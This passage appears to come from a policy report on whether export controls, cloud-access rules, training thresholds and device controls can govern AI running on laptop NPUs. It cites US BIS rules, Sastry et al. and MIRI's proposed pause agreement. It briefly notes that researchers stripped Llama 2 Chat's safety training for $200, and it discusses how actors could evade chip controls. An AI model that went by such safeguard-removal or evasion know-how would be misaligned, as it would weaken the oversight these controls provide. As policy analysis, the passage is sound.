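It is uncertain how long PC processors will stay under the limit, and the dates here are extrapolated from a few products. Intel's Lunar Lake, launched in September 2024, had about 115 TOPS across its NPU and GPU. Panther Lake, which went on sale in January 2026, has 170, an increase of about 34% a year. If that rate continued, Intel's mainstream laptop chips would reach 600 TOPS, and therefore a TPP of 4,800, in about 2030.

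Some desktop machines are closer to the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia advertises its DGX Spark, a small computer for AI developers, at 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Half of that comes from skipping zeros, so the chip's TPP is about 500 × 4 = 2,000. At the same growth rate, a successor would reach the threshold in late 2028.

An NPU alone would take longer to reach 600 TOPS. Qualcomm's laptop NPUs went from 45 TOPS in 2024 to 80 in 2026, an increase of 33% a year, and at that rate would reach 600 in about 2033. Intel's NPU barely changed between Lunar Lake and Panther Lake, and nearly all of the increase in the processor's total TOPS came from the GPU. The first PC processor to reach 600 TOPS will probably do so because of its GPU.

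Manufacturers could also keep their chips just below the 4,800 TPP threshold, because those chips are much easier to sell abroad. Nvidia has already made a slower version of a gaming card, the RTX 4090D, for China. Moving to 4-bit arithmetic wouldn't by itself make chips reach the threshold sooner, because doubling the number of operations per second while halving their bit length leaves TPP unchanged.

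### Server CPUs that crossed the line

Some CPUs have already reached the 3A090 thresholds, though BIS probably didn't intend this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 900 AI chip products using datasheets and news reports up to 2024. It found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for export to China. Another 13, all Intel Xeon server processors, appeared to qualify for an exception that requires the exporter to notify BIS first.

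The Xeons reached the thresholds because of the matrix units in their cores. CPU makers rarely advertise TOPS, so CSET multiplied the operations each core can perform per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Suppose a server CPU has 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, with 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. The result depends on which of its advertised speeds the exporter uses:

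| Clock speed | TOPS | TPP | Density | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GHz (base) | 249 | 1,992 | 1.3 | no |
| 2.9 GHz (all cores boosted) | 380 | 3,041 | 2.0 | yes |

CSET used the boosted speed where it could find one. BIS asks for the theoretical maximum, which supports that choice, but CSET notes that BIS has not settled which speed to use for CPUs and recommends that it do so.

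CSET also sets out what BIS should consider before deciding whether to exempt CPUs altogether. An exemption would give China more chips for running AI models. Chinese companies could also move inference onto CPUs and save their scarce AI chips for training. This is already plausible for some uses. Alibaba's cloud business advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for serving models, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for certain applications.

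The main argument for an exemption is that controls could drive Chinese customers to CPUs from domestic companies such as Loongson and HiSilicon. Buyers might switch even when the processor they want is still legal to export, because they fear losing access later. Intel has much to lose, since it earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, though that figure covers the whole company, not just server chips.

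American companies could reduce the damage by selling CPUs with the matrix units switched off. Intel did something similar with its 2021 Alder Lake processors, disabling a vector feature first through low-level software and later permanently in the hardware. This option weakens the commercial case for an exemption, because Intel could keep selling CPUs while China got less AI computing power from each one. But Chinese customers would still worry about the next rule.

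Note 2 already gives PC processors most of what an exemption would, because it protects them up to a TPP of 4,800. The CPU question will matter more for them as AMD and Intel add matrix units to x86 cores, because the formula counts every processing unit on the chip, including those units along with the NPU and GPU.

### Adding a limit on memory bandwidth

TPP measures only arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to decode speed. Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China, shows how large the difference can be:

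| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Decode limit, 4-gigabyte example model, one user | 838 tokens/s | 1,000 tokens/s |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but can generate text for one user slightly faster. It was just below the October 2023 thresholds, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip.

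In January 2026 BIS began using bandwidth in its licensing policy. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The law firm Pillsbury describes the second measure as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its main memory. BIS previously presumed it would refuse applications to export such chips to China, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

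The rule therefore relaxes the treatment of chips that 3A090 already covers and adds no new ones. It implements a decision that President Trump announced in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

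BIS's conditions require an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from each shipment. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the quantity shipped to American customers, and the exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders. These conditions make sense for expensive server hardware but would be a heavy burden for a consumer product.

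Each chip that BIS names falls on the same side of both limits, so the bandwidth limit has little effect by itself. It would matter for a chip designed mainly for inference, with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory. A chip with a TPP of 10,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second, for example, would still face a presumption of refusal. Panther Lake's memory bandwidth is about 1/43 of the limit, so a bandwidth rule set near this level would not affect laptops.

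Bandwidth does not measure how large a model a chip can hold. Applicants must report how much memory is packaged with the chip, but BIS does not limit that amount.

### Chips that BIS presumes are for data centres

An exporter can look up the performance of a finished Intel processor, but a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, may have to rely on what its customer says a chip can do. BIS found that companies were using intermediaries and shell companies to get around its controls, and concluded that some customers might misstate a chip's performance.

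Its January 2025 rule therefore requires foundries to presume that a logic chip is a data-centre chip under 3A090 if it uses a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, or has non-planar transistors. That includes practically every recent PC and phone processor. The presumption also applies to the companies that package and test chips for foundries, but not to a shop that exports finished laptops.

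The January 2025 rule provided three ways to overcome it:

- The chip's designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or is an "authorized" designer from Taiwan or one of certain trusted countries and agrees to report to the foundry.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

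For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS chose to count transistors because a foundry can estimate their number without trusting the customer. The foundry multiplies the area of the silicon by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 200 million per square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion at 150 square millimetres. This method can overestimate the number, so in close cases the foundry may count from the design file instead.

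BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. CSET pointed out that this warning was almost useless for CPUs, which rarely have such memory. Under the January 2025 rule, a high enough transistor count by itself keeps the presumption in place.

Large PC processors can exceed the limit. Apple's M4 has 28 billion transistors, while its M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion. But Apple is one of 33 companies on the original list of approved designers, along with AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Nvidia and MediaTek. The presumption therefore doesn't block their PC and phone chips, however many transistors they have. These companies still have to classify each chip correctly.

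Smaller designers in trusted countries must apply for approval by 31 December 2026, a deadline BIS (2026) extended from 13 April. After that, a company that has applied can keep its "authorized" status for only 180 days while it waits for a decision.

### What November 2026 changed for foundries

The November 2026 rule closes two of the three routes for many designers, leaving only the one for approved and authorized designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that a foundry or packaging company can no longer clear a chip by counting transistors if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in one of the three country groups of concern or the five newly added countries. The rule also restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

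이 explains that the US government wants to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to split AI designs into chips below the transistor limit, which foundries in South Korea or Taiwan could have made without a licence. The change also affects genuine small designers, which had relied on the transistor routes because they lacked approved status. South Korean manufacturers may lose business as a result, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

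A designer in Singapore can still apply for approval, but a Chinese designer cannot, because BIS excludes companies headquartered in D:5 countries from the list. This exclusion could restrict ordinary consumer chips. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, introduced a 3-nanometre phone processor in 2025 with an NPU and 19 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry that packaged such a chip outside China could have cleared it because it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Under the November rule, the foundry would have to treat a new chip of this kind as a data-centre chip and seek a licence, even though its actual TPP would be far below 1,600.

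Different export rules can therefore apply to two phone processors with the same NPU. A foundry can deliver one designed by Qualcomm without the processor having to pass a size test, but it needs a licence to deliver one designed by a Chinese company. The Chinese company can still normally buy Qualcomm's processor.

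## What controls on chips, data centres and cloud access still reach

US export rules deliberately leave ordinary PC processors almost untouched. The fullest argument for concentrating on large installations is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research centres. The report argues that computing power is the easiest of AI's ingredients to govern because chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, cannot be copied.

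### Four properties of AI chips

The paper's case rests on AI chips being detectable, excludable (whoever holds them can stop others from using them) and quantifiable, and on their concentrated supply chain. In the paper, "AI chips" means high-end data-centre chips. These properties hold less well for an NPU.

A large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. Sastry and colleagues give the example of 20,000 H100s at Amazon, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling. They also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, though they concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. About a million Panther Lake processors would also draw 25 megawatts at their base rating, but they would be spread across homes and offices, where nobody outside could tell whether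 they were running a language model or a spreadsheet.

Excluding users is also easier in a data centre. Most AI developers rent their chips, and a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a shop cannot cut off someone who has bought a laptop.

NPUs do better on quantifiability, because anyone can look up a processor's rating and work out its TPP, the measure used in the export rules. But a regulator can only estimate the number of NPUs in a country from sales figures, while it can count the chips in a data centre.

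Manufacturing is concentrated for both kinds of chip, but design is much less so for processors with NPUs. Nvidia had over 90% of the data-centre GPU design market when Sastry's team wrote, while Apple, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, MediaTek and others all design processors with NPUs. Phone and laptop processors depend on much the same factories and machines as AI accelerators do. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

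### Leaving consumer hardware alone

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments "exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute from governance". Computers are involved in nearly every part of people's lives, so monitoring them could expose private information and give governments power they might abuse. Sastry and colleagues also see little need to monitor small-scale computing. Renting enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million at the time, so a rule at that level would affect no individual, university laboratory or start-up. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022. A summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where some of the paper's authors work, lists a PlayStation 5's GPU and a small academic cluster as exempt.

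The authors warned that the distinction could become less clear. They saw no fundamental obstacle to training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, but in 2024 they called massively decentralised training technically infeasible. Pluralis has since trained a model this way at a small scale, mostly on volunteers' consumer GPUs.

### How cheaper training wears the rules down

Others argue that rules about special chips will gradually stop working. An early version of this argument was based on a hardware comparison from 2019, when Anshumali Shrivastava's laboratory at Rice University trained a network 3.5 times as fast on a 44-core CPU as on an Nvidia V100, then a leading data-centre GPU. Only a few of a network's units respond strongly to any one input, so the team's software predicted which ones would and skipped the rest. The laboratory later worked with Intel to raise the speed advantage to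 as much as seven times.

The method works only when most of a network's units are inactive, and it did not displace GPUs. If the result had held for AI in general, export controls would have targeted the wrong chips, and buyers could have found plenty of suitable ones second-hand.

Later versions of this argument focus on more efficient algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous".

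GPT-4's training gives an idea of how long that might take. Sastry's team puts it at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The example laptop's NPU, at 40% of its peak, performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations in a year, so the computation needed would have to fall about 32,000-fold for the laptop to do the training in that time. If it falls by a factor of three each year, that takes about nine and a half years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, or until late 2032. A cluster of 16 H100s would reach the same point in 2027. The laptop's date is optimistic because it ignores the memory that training needs, but a single invention could bring it forward. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

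Sastry and colleagues accept that progress reduces the computation needed to reach any given ability, but argue that the most capable models will keep needing more computation as long as larger training runs produce better models. Controls on large clusters would then still restrict the development of the most capable models, but would gradually stop restricting access to older abilities.

### Limits on smaller holdings of chips

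Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want the controls to cover much smaller training runs and groups of chips. They believe that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt its development. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

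MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says these numbers are meant to exclude "most household and personal use". It also compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the proposal would cover some machines that Sastry's team would not.

An unmonitored owner of 16 H100s could hardly complete a prohibited run, because the chips would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations at 40% of their peak. They would pass 10²² in 18 days, however, so the lower threshold relies on owners reporting their own runs. The example laptop's NPU would need about 16 years to reach 10²².

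Sixteen H100s would take more than 2,000 years to match the training of Grok 4. Scher's team argues that the limit should still be this strict because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount. For the same reason, the agreement would restrict research into training methods.

A related draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the same danger, explicitly names NPUs. Article II defines AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI, including GPUs, TPUs, NPUs and other AI accelerators, and leaves a fuller definition to an annex. A laptop's NPU might not qualify, because it is only one block of a chip designed mainly for other work.

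If it did, ordinary offices could exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440, about the same as 634 Panther Lake NPUs, or 186 whole Panther Lake processors if their GPUs count too. The limit applies to chips that are in the same place, have links between machines totalling more than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work on a job together. One of the draft's examples is three servers in the same building. Under a literal reading, a company with 700 Panther Lake laptops at its headquarters would need to register them.

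In April 2026, MIRI expanded the agreement's definition of a covered cluster to include any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of "accelerator memory", the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could hide thousands of GPUs in small groups, each below the original limit, and train one model across them over the internet. The agreement already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one group could not easily prove that it belonged to a larger network. Based on simulations, MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

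The new limit could make the laptop problem worse. Its definition refers to accelerator memory, although MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which laptops don't have. An NPU shares the laptop's main memory, so if that memory counted, 41 laptops with 32 gigabytes each would exceed the limit.

MIRI says it wanted limits that ordinary people would never break by accident. Explicitly exempting processors in PCs and phones would serve that aim better than the present wording. It would also clarify whether the agreement's restrictions on research into more efficient AI chips apply to new laptop NPUs. Exempting PCs would weaken the agreement little for now, because they train large models poorly, but Scher's team expects that to change if algorithms keep improving. Even then, the team does not propose monitoring consumer computers, because it doubts that this is possible and considers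 it morally undesirable.

### Chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory

Controls on chip-making equipment apply earliest in the supply chain. A country that cannot buy EUV machines can make fewer advanced chips, and worse ones, whatever their intended use. The United States restricts sales of advanced chip-making tools to China and claims authority over some foreign-made tools that depend on American technology. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended that authority and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

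Controls on chipmaking equipment can limit the supply of NPUs too, so NPUs do not weaken these controls. A Chinese factory with little advanced capacity has to divide it between phone processors, which contain NPUs, and AI accelerators. This also makes the controls imprecise, because they affect chips that nobody considers dangerous.

Controls on high-bandwidth memory are narrower. This memory matters for training models and for serving many people at once, but laptops and phones use ordinary memory. A company could build accelerators with ordinary memory too, but matching the memory bandwidth of one B200 would take about 53 Panther Lake laptops. Someone running a small model at home doesn't need that much bandwidth, so the controls don't affect them.

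The most serious objection to both controls is that they encourage China to build its own supply chain, leaving the United States with less influence over Chinese AI than before. Sastry and colleagues take this risk seriously but expect building one to be extremely difficult, since EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. They add that other machines might make high-end chips, though much less efficiently. Equipment controls are therefore better at delaying a determined country than at stopping it, and they delay its whole chip industry.

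### Sales of data-centre chips

Export licences limit how many accelerators a country can buy, and therefore how large a model its companies can train and how many people they can serve. NPUs can't replace accelerators for either use, so they weaken the control only where a buyer wants to run a model small enough for a PC.

Smuggling is a bigger problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips totalling more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Sastry's team puts the power of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about 1.2 million H100s, enough for several very large training clusters.

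Export controls can still matter even if some chips are smuggled past them. Those 1.2 million chips would be less than 3% of the 44 million H100-equivalents implied by the earlier estimate of world capacity, though the share would be higher if many of them were newer models. Smugglers also have to pay middlemen and do without the manufacturer's support. But export licences do nothing about chips that are already abroad. Scher and colleagues argue that the parties to a serious agreement would have to find those chips too, through sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity use and inspections, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

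Countries that refused to join could also undermine such an agreement. MIRI replies that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could still deter or detect a dangerous project elsewhere. This is plausible for frontier training, which needs all three, but the coalition would not control the PCs that people already own.

### Thresholds for training runs

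Some rules apply to the training run instead of the chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not prohibit runs above the threshold. According to MIRI's summary, an estimated 30 or so models had passed it by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

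A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³. Sastry and colleagues explain the lower figure by noting that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train.

The example NPU would need almost 16,000 years to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so nobody will cross it by training on a laptop. The difficulty is that models small enough to run on a laptop usually stay below the threshold too. Under the rule of six operations per weight per token, a model with 15 billion weights, about the most that fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, would need 111 trillion training tokens to reach it, three times the number used to train Qwen3-8B. Mixture-of-experts models stay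 further below the threshold. One that uses 3 billion weights per token could train on over 500 trillion tokens without crossing it.

A threshold based on computation therefore misses many models that people can run themselves, even as those models improve. Fine-tuning widens this gap because it can change a model's behaviour with little computation. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

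The usual reply is to adjust the threshold. Sastry's team recommends reviewing such figures at least once a year, and the AI Act allows the Commission both to change the number and to designate a model below it. But if regulators kept lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, it would eventually cover university laboratories and small companies. Designating models individually avoids this, but the Commission must first know what a model can do.

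Regulators also have to decide which computation to count. In INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, inference on volunteers' machines made up over 80% of the computation. The AI Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation towards a model's training computation, so this kind of inference should be included, even if NPUs did it one day. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's own records to measure it.

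### Renting chips through the cloud

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

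Since 19 November, a rule has required a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The rule does not make every cloud rental an export. BIS (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

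"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, equal to about 758 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after buying its chips can also need a licence. Existing suppliers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

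The table compares this limit with others. The Panther Lake column shows how many of these laptop processors, counting both NPU and GPU, would together match each limit's peak performance. Only the MIRI proposal might cover them. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the exception for small exports, which was part of the Diffusion Rule that BIS has now largely withdrawn. Sastry et al. give the threshold for reporting clusters, which came from the revoked executive order.

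| Rule or proposal | Limit | H100s | Panther Lake processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI proposal, chips outside monitored sites | 253,440 TPP | 16 | 186 |
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | 12 million TPP | 758 | 8,800 |
| US exception for small exports, 2025 | 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer | 1,700 | 19,800 |
| US reporting of large clusters, 2023 | 10²⁰ operations a second | about 50,000 | 590,000 |

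The new rule's stated purpose, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's term for AI. The limit still allows a fair amount of training. In about five months, 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak could perform roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the total that Scher's team gives for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025.

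A company might also rent several smaller clusters in separate data centres and combine them with a method like DiLoCo, which exchanges updates only occasionally. It is unclear whether BIS would treat those data centres as linked, since they would be working on one job but might have different owners and no other connection. Suppliers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, which should make it harder to hide behind shell companies. These checks do not help much when each supplier sees only its own part of a legal arrangement.

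SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond by training their models at home and running them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would partly defeat the stated purpose if the companies can find enough chips in China. But they would have to train on scarce domestic or smuggled chips, and they would need a licence for any overseas inference above the limit.

Cloud controls have an advantage over export licences, because a supplier can stop providing a service but cannot take back a chip it has sold. The United States also controls remote access through its licences for chips sold to China. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS requires buyers to check who their remote users are and block unauthorised ones, and applicants must list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Sastry and colleagues suggest making access to large amounts of cloud computing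 conditional on safety measures, such as an audit of the model. They argue that regulators should set these conditions, because cloud companies earn money by granting access.

A Chinese company can use NPUs to avoid cloud controls only for small jobs. The remote-access rule covers only the chips that already need export licences and the servers containing them, so a company can run a small model on its employees' laptops without anyone's permission.

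### One user and a hundred thousand

These controls affect one person using a model very differently from an organisation running it for many users or agents. Someone with a laptop and a copy of the model's weights needs no data centre, cloud account or export licence. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that controls on computing power could not reliably reach hardware good enough to run a few copies of a small model. They expected phones to provide a lot of computing power for inference, but doubted that any one organisation could control most of it.

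Large-scale inference is much easier to control. By the earlier calculation, one H100 can serve 148 people at once with the 8-billion-weight example model. The 758 H100s allowed by the remote-access rule could serve about 112,000 people or agents at a time, producing around 16 million tokens a second. The 8,800 laptops with the same peak arithmetic would produce at most about 290,000 tokens a second, less than a fiftieth as many. With a frontier model, the H100s would serve far fewer people, and the laptops could not hold the weights.

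A government could therefore limit how many AI agents a company runs, even if it could not stop the company from running a few. Such a limit would matter for dangers that grow with the amount of work done, such as thousands of agents searching for software flaws or producing propaganda. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators identify who has the most inference capacity, but caution that more computing power does not always mean more risk.

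Other dangers need very little inference. Someone using a model to design a pathogen might need only a few good answers, and could then share the design with anyone. Sastry's team therefore argues that rules on using models cannot prevent the worst harms without rules on how companies develop them. The team also wants society to use the computing power it can control to prepare defences against what people may do with the rest.

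That preparation has to begin before a dangerous model becomes small and widely available. Scher and colleagues argue for halting training early partly for this reason. They write that once a model can do catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments would have to control both training and inference, and the controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

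## Controls on model weights, devices and use

Controls on chips and data centres do little to restrict a person who already has a model's weights and a laptop that can run them. To influence what people do with models on their own laptops, a government has to act before the developer publishes the weights, or else rely on device controls and laws on use.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

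A developer's decision to publish a model's weights determines whether the public gets them. Once they are published, anyone who has downloaded the file can copy and share it, and the copies work without contacting the developer.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating.

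Developers can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly change it for every user. A developer that finds its published model gives dangerous help can release a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the old one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to govern AI through hardware, notes that nobody can recall or patch an open-weight model after its release.

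### The US control on closed weights

In January 2025 the US government added model weights to its export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they followed security rules. For companies based elsewhere, the bureau would normally refuse a licence. The rule also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

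The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this strictness on the grounds that weights are easy to copy. A terrorist group that obtained them once could keep the model's full abilities permanently, and a single diversion could lead to copies worldwide.

The rule did not restrict remote use, so a foreign customer could still send questions to a model in an American data centre. Export law already made a similar distinction for other software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the US government has long considered it an export to offer software for download abroad, but not to let foreigners use software that stays on an American server.

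The threshold was ten times the EU's, far too high to affect laptop-sized models. The bureau saw no point in controlling models below it, because they were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered them too.

Published weights were exempt whatever their size. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also decided that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". Open release let independent researchers study safety and defences, governments test the models for dangers, and small companies build products such as translation tools. Users could fine-tune an open model with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and sometimes more, without bringing it under the rule.

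The exemption also meant that a closed model needed no licence if it was less capable than the best open model, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. A single open model released by a Chinese developer could therefore have freed less capable American closed models from the control.

The government never enforced any of this. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not do so. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, this removed entry 4E091 but kept some other provisions, including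 an exception for exports to chip manufacturers. US export rules now have no entry specifically for model weights, whether open or closed.

### The dispute over open release

The main argument for restricting open release is that a government can lift a restriction later but cannot undo a release. This matters most for abilities that could do great harm in a few uses, such as helping someone design a pathogen. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat for $200.

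Restricting model weights would make independent research harder. The phone tests by Cai's team and Chen's measurements of decode speed both needed models that the researchers could run and modify on their own hardware. Developers could give weights only to approved laboratories, but Meta tried something similar with the first Llama model and the weights leaked.

Restrictions on open models would also affect competition, because small companies can build on these models without depending on a larger rival's prices and terms. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from a ban on open ones, so regulators should be cautious about their advice on it.

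Foreign developers are the biggest practical obstacle. An American ban could have stopped OpenAI from releasing gpt-oss and Thinking Machines Lab from releasing Inkling 2 Mini, but not Alibaba from releasing Qwen4. Laptop owners would have lost little, because Qwen4 scores higher than Inkling on the Artificial Analysis index. In April 2025, seven Republican senators made a similar argument about the diffusion rule as a whole, warning that it would push other countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

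This objection is weaker for a model that is ahead of any foreign model. If an American company is the first to build a model with some dangerous ability, keeping the weights private delays the ability's spread until someone else catches up. That might take roughly four months, going by Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best open models trail the frontier. A national restriction can therefore delay the spread for a while, but a longer delay would need an agreement that includes China.

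The EU regulates open models without banning their release. Its AI Act exempts their developers from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks even if it publishes the weights. The assessment is most useful before publication, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

### Drivers, operating systems and app stores

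Once a model is public, a government could try to control the software that runs it. An NPU's manufacturer usually supplies its compiler and driver, so the manufacturer could make the compiler reject models on a prohibited list.

Such a list would be hard to keep complete, because people routinely quantize and fine-tune models, so one model soon exists in hundreds of versions. The compiler also runs before the user types anything, so it cannot detect whether the model will write a business letter or a fraudulent one. To detect how someone uses a model, the device would have to inspect the prompts and answers.

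In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. A system that read people's conversations with a local model would be much more intrusive, and it would have to interpret new text instead of matching known pictures.

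Nvidia's attempt to restrict cryptocurrency mining shows how a control in a driver can fail. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card designed to detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed. Within a month, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Ethereum mining was also easier to detect than harmful AI use would be, because it involved one particular calculation, whereas a language model does much the same arithmetic whatever the user asks.

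A control on the NPU's software would also miss most people who run language models at home, since their programs usually use the GPU or CPU. Controls in operating systems and app stores could cover all three processors. Apple has a lot of control over iPhones, because in most countries users can normally install apps only from Apple's store. Users of Windows PCs and Macs can install programs from almost anywhere, and many programs for running models are open source.

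App stores are better suited to discouraging casual misuse. They can remove apps that advertise fake nude images, for example, or require apps with built-in models to filter their output. Governments have begun to give stores legal duties, such as a 2025 Utah law that requires them to verify users' ages. But stores don't review the programs and models that PC users can get elsewhere.

### Mechanisms for governing chips

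Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by purpose. Monitoring mechanisms collect information about how people use chips, verification mechanisms help prove that a developer's claims are true, and enforcement mechanisms stop or punish violations. Some would be built into the chip, while others, such as export controls, would not. Ansari gives each mechanism one of four feasibility ratings, or more than one if some versions are easier to build than others.

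| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
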